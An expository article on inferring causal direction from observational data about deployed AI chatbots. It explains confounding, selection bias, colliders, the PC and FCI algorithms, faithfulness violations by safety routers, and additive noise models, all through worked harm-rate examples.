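# Inferring causal direction from observational data about deployed AI behavior

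## The question of causal direction in deployment data

A deployment log records what users typed to an AI system, what the system replied, which version of the model was running, when each exchange took place, and any feedback users gave. Company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers study these logs, along with surveys of users, when they suspect that a system has harmed people. They usually find an association, such as more harm among users of one chatbot than another, or among heavy users than light ones. The system may have caused the harm, people already at risk may have chosen the system, or something else may have caused both the use and the harm. Inferring causal direction from observational data means telling these cases apart without a purpose-built experiment.

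*She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found a gap of this kind in a survey of 204 heavy users of Replika, an app marketed as a companion, or ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. Replika users averaged 4.21 on a measure of depression over the past week, and ChatGPT users averaged 3.09. The survey can't establish whether Replika caused the difference, because participants chose their own chatbot and were each measured only once. The Replika users were also older (39 on average, against 32), less educated and poorer. The study controlled for demographic characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this can't remove differences that nobody measured, such as how low people felt before they signed up.

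Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe their field as the study of the effects of interventions, and say that it needs assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistics. An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of the value its usual causes would have given it. For example, a researcher could assign people to chatbots by lottery. The causal direction between two associated variables depends on which one would change if someone intervened on the other. A causal graph shows this direction, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effect.

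### Five structures behind one association

In the simplest graph, the model affects the user (chatbot → harm). In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to label 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They found about 50 cases in which people sent AI-drafted messages to romantic interests, relatives or former partners, then told the chatbot they regretted it. If someone had intervened to replace the drafts with different replies, those messages presumably would not have been sent. The evidence for the arrow is the users' own account in the same chat, which is more than most logs contain but is not proof.

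Causation can also run from user to model. Someone whose depression deepens may use a chatbot more and write things that draw different replies. For *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025. After adjustment for age, income and other background variables, daily AI users scored about one point higher on a 27-point depression questionnaire than people who never used AI, and their odds of at least moderate depression were about 30% higher. The researchers write that these results fit AI use causing depression, but are "equally consistent" with depression leading to more AI use, or with neither causing the other. In a study of Chinese adolescents described in the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but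 dependence did not predict worsening mental health, as one would expect if causation ran from user to model.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them associated even if neither affects the other. For example, losing a job can make a person depressed and also give them more time to use a chatbot (use ← job loss → depression). In data about AI, confounding often enters through user selection, which is users' choice of whether, when and how to use a system. *AI Chatbots & Teen Social Emotional Skills* (Gallagher, 2025) reports that in a Pew Research Center (2025) poll of 1,458 US teenagers, 62% of those in higher-income households used ChatGPT, while Character.ai, a companion service, was more popular among lower- and middle-income teenagers, at 14%. Any harm that is correlated with family income will therefore differ between the two services' users, even if neither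 chatbot affects it. Sharma and colleagues expect the rates they measured to vary between providers both because models answer the same request differently and because different models attract different people.

The company's own software can also introduce confounding. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router, a program that decides which of several models will answer a query. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, that model's logged results look worse than they would if every model received the same mix of queries. Query difficulty is the confounder because it affects both which model is chosen and whether the answer fails.

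Selection into the data can create an association between two variables even when they have no common cause. A collider is a common effect of two variables, and looking only at cases with a given value of it can make them appear related. Suppose two chatbots have 1,000 users each, and 10% of users come to harm with either. Chatbot B asks everyone for feedback, and half of the harmed users and half of the others respond. Chatbot A never asks, so half of its harmed users write in but only 5% of the others do. B's feedback file then holds 50 harmed users out of 500, or 10%, while A's holds 50 out of 95, or 53%. Giving feedback is the collider, and an analyst who has only the feedback files will conclude that A is about five times as dangerous.

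Sharma and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they looked for trends. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so they used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least moderate potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after the release of two new models. The researchers decline to attribute the rise to any single cause. A new model alone should have produced a sudden jump, but the rise was gradual. As models improve, users may also give fewer thumbs-down ratings for ordinary failures, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of the rated sample. Incident databases have the same weakness because they contain only the harms that someone chose to report.

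The last structure is feedback between turns, where the user and the model affect each other. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers randomly assign a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist steers the exchange towards civility, while the troll answers with an insult and the conversation escalates. How much rudeness each person meets depends on who they are, even though the assignment was random. A trait of the user shapes the user's message, which enters the conversation's history and so shapes the AI's next message. The same trait also affects the outcome. Sharma and colleagues found this sort of escalation in most of the real conversations they had flagged for distorting users' beliefs.

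Comparing like with like, the usual remedy for confounding, fails when there is feedback. A user's distress halfway through a conversation is a confounder for later replies because it influences them, but it is also partly an effect of earlier replies. *Causal Inference* (2024), a standard textbook, devotes a chapter to this pattern, which it calls treatment-confounder feedback. Evidence for Action's *Methods Notes* (2021) gives a parallel from housing policy. A housing subsidy can change a family's later income, and so can unmeasured family traits that also affect the children's cognition. Later income is therefore a collider, and comparing only families with equal later income creates a non-causal association between the subsidy and those traits. Comparing only users who were equally distressed mid-conversation likewise creates an association between the earlier replies and users' unmeasured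 traits, since a user who stayed calm through a run of bad replies was probably more resilient to begin with.

These structures can all hold at once, and in a large service some mixture is likely.

### A gap with no effect behind it

Suppose that 10,000 people each use one of two chatbots, A or B, and that neither chatbot has any effect on harm. Before they start, 2,000 of them are distressed, and 1,600 of those choose A. Another 2,000 choose A from the 8,000 who are not distressed. Whichever chatbot they use, 10% of the distressed people and 1% of the rest come to harm.

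| Users | Chatbot | Number | Harmed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | A | 1,600 | 160 | 10% |
| Distressed | B | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Not distressed | A | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |
| Not distressed | B | 6,000 | 60 | 1% |
| Everyone | A | 3,600 | 180 | 5.0% |
| Everyone | B | 6,400 | 100 | 1.6% |

Users of A come to harm more than three times as often as users of B. The whole difference comes from who they are: 44% of A's users are distressed, against 6% of B's. Comparing users within each group removes the gap, since the rates are 10% and 10%, then 1% and 1%. To get a single figure for each chatbot, an analyst weights each group's rate by that group's share of the whole population:

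P(harm if everyone used A) = P(harm | A, distressed) × P(distressed) + P(harm | A, not distressed) × P(not distressed)

This gives 10% × 0.2 + 1% × 0.8 = 2.8% for A, and the same calculation for B also gives 2.8%. The calculation is valid here because distress is the only confounder and each group contains users of both chatbots. If every distressed person had chosen A, there would have been no distressed users of B to compare them with.

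If nobody had logged distress, the analyst would have only the bottom two rows. A world in which all users are alike and A really does raise the risk of harm from 1.6% to 5.0% would produce exactly the same rows. Only an intervention would distinguish the two worlds. If everyone were moved to chatbot B, 280 people would still come to harm in the world where the choice of chatbot has no effect, but about 156 would in the world where A is dangerous. Logging a million users instead of ten thousand would not help the analyst tell which world produced the data.

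A causal effect is identified if, under stated assumptions, enough data of the available kind would determine it. If the log records distress, and we assume that nothing else influences both choice and harm, the effect of A is identified and equals zero. Without the record of distress, the effect is not identified. Frauen and colleagues give another case, in which developers evaluate a system only through an AI judge that is biased towards long answers. Collecting more of the judge's scores makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

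In practice, investigators usually have an imperfect label for distress. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of distressed users and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among flagged users, the harm rates are 9.3% for A and 5.6% for B; among unflagged users, they are 2.3% and 1.1%. After weighting, the risks are 3.7% and 2.0%. About half of the original gap remains, even though the chatbot has no effect in this example. The classifier's error rates would look respectable in most validation reports, but an analyst who wrote that the gap "persists after controlling for distress" would be drawing the wrong conclusion from correct arithmetic.

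### Direction, size and the single case

People who ask whether a chatbot caused an outcome often conflate three questions that need separate answers. They may want to know which way causation runs, how large the effect is, or whether the effect occurred in a particular case.

Suppose now that chatbot A raises the risk of harm among distressed users from 10% to 12% and doesn't affect anyone else. The graph gains an arrow from chatbot to harm, so anyone who blames A is right about the direction. The raw comparison shows harm among 5.9% of A's users and 1.6% of B's, a gap of 4.3 percentage points. But only a fifth of people are distressed, and their risk rises by two points, so moving the whole population from B to A would raise the overall rate of harm by only 0.4 points, less than a tenth of the raw gap.

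If A protects nobody, 160 of the 192 distressed users of A who come to harm would have come to harm anyway, and 32 would not. Those 32 can't be identified from the rates. Establishing whether the system caused the harm in a particular case, which is a question of individual causation, requires evidence about that case. *Causal Models*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists predictions about interventions and claims about counterfactuals as separate outputs of a causal model. A decision to withdraw chatbot A depends on how withdrawal would change the rate of harm, while an injured user's claim depends on what would have happened to that user without the chatbot.

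The size of an effect also can't be interpreted until the intervention is specified. Fresh and Shin distinguish the effect of deploying one conversational system instead of another, the effect of changing a single message while the history stays fixed, and the effect of a feature such as incivility. These effects generally differ in size. A company that randomly assigns users to a warm or a cool version of its chatbot will learn the effect of switching versions but not the effect of warmth itself, since the warm version may also write longer replies, sound more expert and keep people talking. Fresh and Shin also point out that the same sentence can read as sincere after a respectful exchange and as patronizing after a dismissive one.

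### What logs hold and what they lack

Logs usually contain the full text of prompts and replies, with times and model versions, and sometimes a stable identifier that links one person's conversations. They mostly lack information about what happened to the user. They rarely include a measure of the person's state before first use, and they end when the person closes the window. Sharma and colleagues studied single conversations and warn that some inferences, especially about whether users acted on the advice, need context from several. If someone acts on bad advice and never returns to say so, the log contains no trace of the harm. The researchers therefore regard their counts of realized harm as a probable lower bound.

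Outcome data also exist for only some users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) linked conversations to user identifiers and added a survey that received 4,076 responses. The survey was an optional pop-up that appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although the voice feature under study was at first available only on mobile devices. Respondents had to use the website and choose to answer, and either condition could be a collider.

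Many of the most important variables in such studies, such as distress, dependence or delusion, are labels that another AI model has assigned. Phang and colleagues ran roughly 36 million automatic classifications over more than 3 million conversations. To protect privacy, no human read the conversations. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their classifier's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's. This is a lenient test because their scale has only four levels, from none to severe. A classifier that always answered "mild" would pass on every conversation that humans did not rate severe. Their screening step, which discards irrelevant conversations before the main classifier runs, kept almost 90% of the relevant ones. Both teams present their labels as a broad description of usage and disclaim high precision.

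Classifier errors that correlate with usage or with one another bias causal estimates more than random errors do. One version of the ChatGPT classifiers checks each message and flags the whole conversation if any message triggers it. Phang and colleagues note that this biases long conversations towards false positives, and they ran a separate analysis to adjust for it. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, independently, it will wrongly flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. People who have long conversations would then appear more dependent than people who don't, whether or not they were.

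A related problem arises when one model rates both the supposed cause and the supposed effect from a single transcript. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with more vulnerable users also had more potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions, with Claude Opus 4.5 assigning both ratings. The pattern may well be real, but a transcript full of anguished language could raise both ratings. The model's reaction to the text would then be a common cause of the two that isn't recorded in the log.

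## Conditional independence tests and the PC and FCI algorithms

We can't infer causal direction from the association between two variables alone, but measuring a third variable sometimes makes it possible, because different causal graphs can imply different independences among three or more variables. The PC and FCI algorithms test data for these independences and infer which graphs could have produced them.

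### How a graph implies independences

Two variables are independent given a third if, among cases with the same value of the third, knowing one does not help predict the other. In a chain such as model version → reply length → session time, version affects session time only through reply length, so the two are dependent overall but independent among sessions with equally long replies. A fork, such as chatbot ← distress → harm, implies the same pattern. In the earlier example of chatbots A and B, users of A came to harm three times as often as users of B, but the gap disappeared among equally distressed users.

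Observational data cannot distinguish the chain X → Z → Y from the fork X ← Z → Y, however large the sample. The chain has the joint distribution P(X) P(Z | X) P(Y | Z). Since P(X) P(Z | X) = P(Z) P(X | Z), this equals P(Z) P(X | Z) P(Y | Z), which is the joint distribution for the fork. The reversed chain, X ← Z ← Y, also gives the same distribution.

In a collider, X → Z ← Y, the pattern is reversed, with X and Y independent overall but dependent given Z. In the earlier example of feedback files, harm was unrelated to which chatbot people used among all users, but among those who gave feedback, chatbot A looked five times as dangerous as chatbot B. Neither a chain nor a fork can produce this pattern, so independence tests can distinguish a collider from both.

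Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025, *How PC-based Methods Err*). When there are no hidden variables, graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and share every collider whose two causes are not linked to each other. Independence tests can narrow the possibilities to one class of equivalent graphs, but they can't distinguish between the graphs in that class.

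Inferring a causal graph from data requires two assumptions. Under the Markov condition, every variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. Faithfulness is the converse assumption that every independence in the data comes from the graph, not from effects that cancel out. Faithfulness is restrictive. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, note that four variables can show 18,300 different patterns of conditional independence, and that acyclic graphs can faithfully represent fewer than 1,000 of them.

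### The PC algorithm

PC is named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who published it in 1991. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) lists its assumptions as faithfulness, no cycles, and no unmeasured common causes. Suppose a log records whether each user had a free trial (T), whether a rival service had an outage in their region (O), how many hours they used the chatbot (U), and how badly they slept (S). Suppose also that the true graph is T → U ← O, with U → S.

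1. **Remove edges.** PC begins by linking every pair of variables, which gives six links here. It deletes a link when it finds a set of other variables that makes the pair independent, trying the empty set first and then larger ones. T and O are independent outright. T and S are independent given U, and so are O and S. The links T–U, O–U and U–S remain.
2. **Orient colliders.** PC then looks for pairs that share a neighbor but have no link to each other. T and O became independent without any help from U, so U must be a collider between them: T → U ← O. T and S became independent only given U, so U is not a collider between those two.
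3. **Propagate.** PC directs the remaining links wherever one direction would create a new collider or a cycle. An arrow from S to U would make U a collider between T and S, which the tests have already excluded. The arrow must therefore be U → S, and heavy use causes bad sleep.

If the log had not recorded outages, PC would have found only T–U–S, with U as a non-collider, and left both links undirected.

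Each test relies on its own assumptions. A common choice, Fisher's z test, checks whether two variables are still correlated after a linear adjustment for other variables, so it can miss a curved relationship. Faltenbacher and colleagues point out that no test can detect every kind of conditional dependence.

### FCI and its output marks

PC assumes that there are no unmeasured common causes, which is implausible for chatbot logs because they rarely record users' state before first use. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), FCI (Fast Causal Inference) allows both hidden common causes and selection into the data, but still needs the Markov condition, faithfulness and correct test results. It also takes considerably more computation than PC.

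FCI starts with a circle at both ends of every link, meaning "not yet known". It removes links and orients colliders much as PC does, then applies further rules that replace circles with arrowheads or tails. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) explains what a circle in the final graph means: some graphs that fit the test results have an arrowhead there and others have a tail. When there is no selection, the marks have these meanings:

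| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B, directly or through other variables; a hidden variable may also affect both |
| A ↔ B | Neither causes the other, and they share a hidden cause |
| A o→ B | B does not cause A; either A causes B, or they share a hidden cause, or both |
| A o–o B | The tests do not settle either end |

A fifth mark, a plain line with no arrowheads, is a sign of selection bias (*Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding*, 2026).

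For the sleep example, FCI returns T o→ U ←o O and U → S. It can no longer determine whether the free trial causes heavier use or only shares a hidden cause with it, but it keeps the arrow from use to bad sleep. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2016) proves that this four-variable pattern also excludes a hidden confounder of U and S, if the assumptions hold and there is no selection. Such a confounder would make U a collider between the free trial and the confounder. The free trial and bad sleep would then be dependent among people with equal hours of use, but the tests found them independent.

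Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, stress that the output of PC or FCI represents a whole class of causal models. They also argue against letting a language model fill in the missing directions, because nobody could then tell whether an arrow came from the data or from the language model's training text. When selection is possible, even the arrows in FCI's output are hard to interpret, and Versteeg, Zhang and Mooij (2022), in *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias*, knew of no general rule for reading causal relations from that output.

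### A random offer of a new model

Suppose a company has 10,000 users and offers a new model to a random half of them. Let R be whether a user received the offer, M the model they used, and Y whether they have a harm label. Users can decline the offer, and nobody else can use the new model. The table gives the percentage of users with a harm label in three possible worlds.

| World | Not offered (all on old model) | Offered | Offered, but stayed on old model |
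|---|---|---|---|
| New model harmless; distressed users prefer it | 2.8% | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| New model harmful; choice unrelated to distress | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| New model harmful; distressed users prefer it | 2.8% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

The harmless world is the earlier example of chatbots A and B, with the same numbers and a random offer that 80% of distressed users and 25% of the others accept. Among people who received the offer, users of the new model again come to harm three times as often as those who declined it, but this time the tests can show that the model is not the cause. The offer (R) and harm (Y) are independent, since the rate of harm is 2.8% with or without the offer. Among users of the old model they are dependent, with a rate of 1.6% with the offer and 2.8% without it, because the offer drew most of the distressed users to the new model. Model choice (M) is therefore a collider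 on the path R → M ← distress → Y. If M caused Y, the offer would have changed the rate of harm, unless something cancelled the effect. Faithfulness assumes no such cancellation, so under that assumption M does not cause Y.

In the world where choice is unrelated to distress, 40% of users accept the offer, and harm is 5% with the new model and 2% with the old. R and Y are dependent, because the harm rate is 3.2% with an offer and 2.0% without one. They are independent given M, because users of the old model have the same risk with or without an offer. This implies that M causes Y without confounding. A hidden confounder would have made M a collider, and the risk among users of the old model would then have depended on the offer, as it does in the harmless world. The new model therefore raises the risk of harm by 5% − 2%, or three percentage points.

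In the last world, distressed users again prefer the new model, and the model raises their risk from 10% to 12%. R and Y are dependent both overall and given M, but these tests alone can't show whether M causes Y, because the offer might have raised harm by another route. For example, if the announcement brought distressed people back to the app late at night, the figures could be the same even if the model were harmless. An analyst who assumes that the offer acts only through the model can conclude that the model is harmful, but has to justify that assumption from knowledge of how the offer worked.

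The causal conclusion in this example depends mainly on the offer being random. Mooij and colleagues show that a randomized trial amounts to a single dependence test: if R is random, there is no selection bias, and R and Y are dependent, then R causes Y, even without assuming faithfulness. If R is instead something users control, such as a paid subscription, and subscription and harm are dependent overall but independent given the model, then three graphs fit equally well: subscription → model → harm, subscription ← model → harm, and subscription ← model ← harm, in which the model does not cause harm.

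Randomizing the offer does not protect against selection afterwards, for instance if only users who answer a survey have a harm label. Versteeg and colleagues tested this on 200 simulated systems, all with a graph chosen because it can mislead causal inference. A method that looks for the pattern "dependent overall, independent given M" made 2 false causal claims with unselected data and 595 with selected data, although its true findings hardly changed. An automated search over possible graphs confirmed that no independence pattern among three variables can establish causation once selection is possible. The four-variable pattern from the sleep example can, and a method that looks for it made only 2 false claims in the selected data. A company that can't rule out selection would therefore need a second, unrelated influence on which model people use.

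### Where deployment data break the assumptions

A safety system can break faithfulness by offsetting the harm a new model would add. Suppose an old model harms 2% of users and a new one would harm 4%. The company launches the new model with a router that sends half of its conversations to a fallback that harms nobody, so the rate of harm stays at 2%. PC finds that model and harm are independent and deletes the link between them. Among conversations that the router left alone, however, the rate of harm is 4% with the new model and 2% with the old. PC therefore makes the router a collider (model → router ← harm). An analyst would wrongly conclude that the new model itself is no more harmful than the old one and that the router reacts to harm. FCI would make the same mistake about the model, because it also relies on faithfulness.

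Faltenbacher and colleagues construct the same failure with linear equations and show that no one can detect it from the test results, because the wrong graph fits every test that PC ran. Outside knowledge might help, since an analyst who knows that the router acts before any harm occurs would reject the arrow from harm to router.

In a linear model with randomly drawn effect sizes, faithfulness almost always holds, because the combinations that cancel exactly have zero volume. This is the usual defense of assuming faithfulness. But Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, argue that cancellation is very likely in engineered systems and living cells, because both contain controls that keep outputs stable. For example, a company aims for cancellation when it tightens its router until harm returns to the old level.

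Conversation breaks the assumption of no cycles. If a log has one row per conversation, with the average hostility of the user and of the chatbot, each variable causes the other and no acyclic graph is correct. Splitting the log by turn removes the cycle, since a message can affect only later messages, but turns within a conversation are not independent samples, as the standard tests require. *A Constraint-Based Algorithm For Causal Discovery with Cycles* (2018) presents a method that allows cycles, hidden variables and selection bias, though the data must still be faithful to some graph.

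Labeling errors leave dependences that the true graph does not contain. In the earlier example with an imperfect distress classifier, about half of the gap between two equally safe chatbots remained after adjustment. PC would therefore keep a link between chatbot and harm, and a larger log would make it more certain to do so. Errors in the harm label can also depend on the model. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, as in the earlier example, a new model that lengthens conversations from 10 messages to 20 will raise the share of conversations with a false flag from about 10% to 18%. If that model were offered at random, the tests would find the pattern "M causes Y", which would hold for the label but not for actual harm. Mooij and colleagues assume that the data contain no measurement error.

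### Why there is no guaranteed error rate

Suppose again that the new model is harmful and distressed users prefer it, and that all the assumptions hold. The offer raises the rate of harm from 2.80% to 3.12%. With 10,000 users, a standard test at the 5% level will miss this difference about five times in six. An analyst will then usually find R and Y independent overall but dependent given M, and conclude that the model does not cause harm. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 88,000 users.

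A larger sample solves the problem in this example, but no sample is large enough for every case. Without its safety router, the new model doubles the rate of harm. Suppose the router cancels almost all of that increase and leaves a difference of 0.01 percentage points. The data are now faithful, because the independence is no longer exact, but the company would need about 30 million conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the router left a tenth of that difference, the company would need a hundred times as many conversations.

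Robins and colleagues proved this argument formally. They showed that when there may be hidden confounders, the Markov and faithfulness assumptions permit pointwise consistent tests of causation but not uniformly consistent ones. A test is pointwise consistent if, in each possible world, its chance of error approaches zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if one sample size keeps the error below a chosen level in all worlds where the effect exceeds a given size. For any sample size, there is a faithful world with a large causal effect whose data look almost exactly like those of a world with none. The result covers the pattern "dependent overall, independent given M" and applies to any procedure, including Bayesian ones. For the same reason, no method can give valid confidence intervals for the effect that reliably narrow as data accumulate. When the time order of the variables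 is unknown, the problem arises even without hidden confounders.

Randomized experiments do not have this limit, because the effect of a randomized variable is a difference between two observable rates. In the example of the new model, a company can therefore bound its error about whether the offer causes harm, but not its error when it infers from independence tests that the model itself is harmless.

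A stronger assumption can restore the guarantee. Spirtes and Zhang (2014) replied to Robins and colleagues in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* with a condition that excludes near-cancellation. Roughly, when three variables are all directly linked, a strong direct effect between two of them must produce a dependence that is at least proportionately strong. A well-tuned safety router also violates this condition.

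### Detecting errors, and intervening to avoid them

PC builds later steps on earlier ones, so one wrong test result can cause errors in distant parts of the graph. Faltenbacher and colleagues give a simple case in which X affects Y and Y affects Z, each with a coefficient of 0.2, so the effect of X on Z is 0.04. With 1,000 samples, Fisher's test will miss this effect about three times in four. When it does, PC deletes the link between X and Z without testing whether they are independent given Y, makes Y a collider, and reverses the true arrow from Y to Z. In another of their examples, PC mistakes a non-collider for a collider and then orients other arrows away from it. The software reports a conflict where these arrows meet arrows from a genuine collider. Elsewhere, the wrong arrows look trustworthy because nothing contradicts them.

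To catch some of these errors, Faltenbacher and colleagues propose a coherency score, the share of PC's test results that agree with its final graph. They applied it to a dataset of 392 cars that a popular software library uses to demonstrate PC. The standard run shows no conflicts, but its score is 0.917, which means that about one test in twelve contradicts the graph. Either some tests are wrong or PC's assumptions are. A low score that does not improve with more data suggests that an assumption is false. A perfect score is only weak evidence that the graph is correct, since the router example and the chain of weak effects would both pass.

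Mazaheri and colleagues put interventions before independence tests. Their method intervenes on each variable in turn and records which others change. It then checks each possible direct effect by fixing the variables in between and intervening again. In the router example, swapping models changes how often the router acts but not the rate of harm. Changing the router does change the rate of harm, so the model might affect harm through the router, directly, or both. With the router switched off, swapping models raises the rate of harm from 2% to 4%, which reveals the direct effect that PC missed. The method requires only that an intervention has a visible effect once the alternative paths are blocked, so it still works when paths cancel. In simulations with cancelling paths, it recovered most of the graph, while two methods that partly rely on independence tests did badly even though they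 also had data from interventions.

The method assumes no hidden confounders, and it may need to set several variables at once. When interventions had only weak effects, a version of PC that used the interventions to direct its links did better. A company can switch off its own router for a test, if it is willing to put some users at more risk, but it can't set how distressed those users are. An outside investigator with only the logs can't change either the router or the users' distress.

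## Additive noise models and the shape of the data

When a log records only two variables, such as hours of chatbot use and a distress score, conditional independence tests can't determine the causal direction between them. Additive noise models use the shape of the scatter around the trend, which those tests ignore. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) sets out the simplest version of the problem, in which either X causes Y or Y causes X, with no hidden confounder, selection or feedback. Few deployment logs meet these conditions, but the method is easiest to follow when they hold.

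### Why Gaussian data hide the direction

Suppose a cause X and a noise term N are independent, both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and together produce the effect Y = X + N. Someone who believes that Y causes X can write the same data as

X = ½Y + M, where M = ½X − ½N.

Here M is the noise. Its covariance with Y is half the variance of X minus half the variance of N, which is zero, so M and Y are uncorrelated. Because they are jointly Gaussian, they are also independent. The backward model therefore has independent noise too, and it fits the data exactly as well as the true one. The models differ only in the effects of interventions. Raising X by one raises Y by one in the true model but leaves Y unchanged in the backward model.

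The same thing happens with any slope and any variances. If Y = aX + N, the backward slope is a·var(X) / (a²·var(X) + var(N)), and the leftover noise is again independent of Y. *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues, 2006) explains that covariances contain everything we can learn from Gaussian data about how variables are related, and that the covariance of X with Y is the same as that of Y with X.

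### What breaks the symmetry

Now let X and N each be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and again let Y = X + N. In the forward direction, the noise is 0 or 1 with equal chance whatever the value of X. In the backward direction, the best prediction of X is the average of X at each value of Y, which is ½Y.

| Y | Chance | Possible values of X | Prediction of X | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ¼ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
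| 1 | ½ | 0 or 1, equally often | ½ | −½ or +½ |
| 2 | ¼ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The residual, the gap between the actual and predicted values, averages zero in every row, so it is uncorrelated with Y, as in the Gaussian case. But it is not independent of Y, because it is always zero when Y is 0 or 2 and never zero when Y is 1. Different predictions would not make it independent, since X has one possible value when Y is 0 and two when Y is 1. The backward model therefore fails, which leaves X → Y.

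Shimizu and colleagues turned this asymmetry into a general method, LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model). It assumes that every variable is a linear function of its causes plus noise, that the noise terms are independent and non-Gaussian, and that there are no cycles or hidden confounders. Under these assumptions, enough data determine the whole causal graph and the strength of every effect. For two variables, *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013) shows that a linear model with independent noise can be reversed into another such model only if the cause and the noise are both Gaussian.

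LiNGAM treats each observed variable as a mixture of the noise terms. To find the graph, it separates the mixture with independent component analysis, a technique for recovering independent sources from combined signals, and then looks for an ordering in which no variable depends on the noise of a later one. LiNGAM does not require faithfulness, so an exact cancellation like the one in the earlier safety router example would not lead to the wrong graph if the variables were continuous and met LiNGAM's assumptions.

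A curved relationship can also break the symmetry, even when everything else is Gaussian. Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008), in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, consider models of the form

Y = f(X) + N, with N independent of X,

where f can be almost any function. For a given X, the distribution of Y always has the same shape and merely shifts with f(X). In the other direction, the shape usually changes. If f(x) = x + x³, for example, the curve is steep far from zero and flatter near it. A given value of Y therefore pins X down tightly where the curve is steep and loosely where it is flat, so the backward residuals have different spreads at different values of Y.

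Hoyer and colleagues prove that this asymmetry normally holds if the functions and densities are smooth and the densities are positive everywhere. A backward model exists only if the logarithm of the cause's density solves a particular third-order differential equation, whose terms depend on f and the noise. Once f and the noise are fixed, three numbers determine a solution, such as its value, slope and curvature at one point. It takes infinitely many numbers to describe all the densities a cause could have, so almost none of them solve the equation.

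*On the Identifiability of the Post-Nonlinear Causal Model* (Zhang and Hyvärinen, 2012) lists all five classes of exceptions. One is the linear Gaussian case. In another, the function is linear and the cause and noise both come from a certain skewed family, which includes one type of Gumbel distribution. In the other three, the function always rises or always falls but flattens at one end, and the distributions have exponential tails on at least one side. The direction is always identified if the function takes the same value twice, as it would if light and heavy users were both more distressed than moderate ones.

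These theorems assume that an additive noise model holds in the true direction. They do not show that real mechanisms have additive noise. Mooij and colleagues call the step from "the model fits only from X to Y" to "X causes Y" an empirical assumption, and they can't say how likely the conclusion is to be right.

### Testing both directions

The procedure of Hoyer and colleagues has four steps:

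1. Test whether X and Y are dependent, and stop if they are not.
2. Fit a flexible curve that predicts Y from X, and test whether the residuals are independent of X.
3. Swap the variables and repeat.
4. If exactly one direction passes, choose it. If both pass, the data can't tell them apart. If neither passes, no additive noise model describes the data. In the last two cases, abstain.

The independence test has to detect changes in spread and shape, because fitting the curve already removes any correlation. A common choice is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares how similar pairs of cases are on one variable with how similar they are on the other.

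Hoyer and colleagues tried the procedure on eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser. The model in which an eruption's length determines the wait until the next one passed (p = 0.5), and the reverse model failed (p = 4 × 10⁻⁹). When they instead paired each wait with the length of the eruption that followed, both models failed, so the procedure chose neither direction. The result was less clear for altitude and temperature at 349 German weather stations. The model in which altitude causes temperature had a p-value of 0.017, against 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the reverse. The 2% threshold from their simulations would have rejected both, but they counted the result as a success because one direction fitted so much better.

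Large samples make this problem worse. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2009), in *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models*, tested whether the sex of abalone, a shellfish, determines their length. With 1,000 animals, the test did not reject the model (p = 0.17), but as they added the rest of the 4,177, the p-value fell below any reasonable threshold. Real noise is only approximately additive, and a large enough sample makes the deviation detectable. With a log of a million users, the test would probably reject both directions for almost any pair of variables.

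An analyst can then abstain or choose the direction whose residuals are less dependent. Mooij and colleagues always choose a direction, partly because nobody had worked out a reliable threshold for dependence. Errors in the fitted curve can make residuals look dependent even in the true direction. They prove that, with enough data, this choice is correct if an additive noise model holds in exactly one direction. If it holds in neither, the method still returns a direction, without any warning that it is unsupported. On their 100 real cause-effect pairs, the method chose correctly about 63% of the time.

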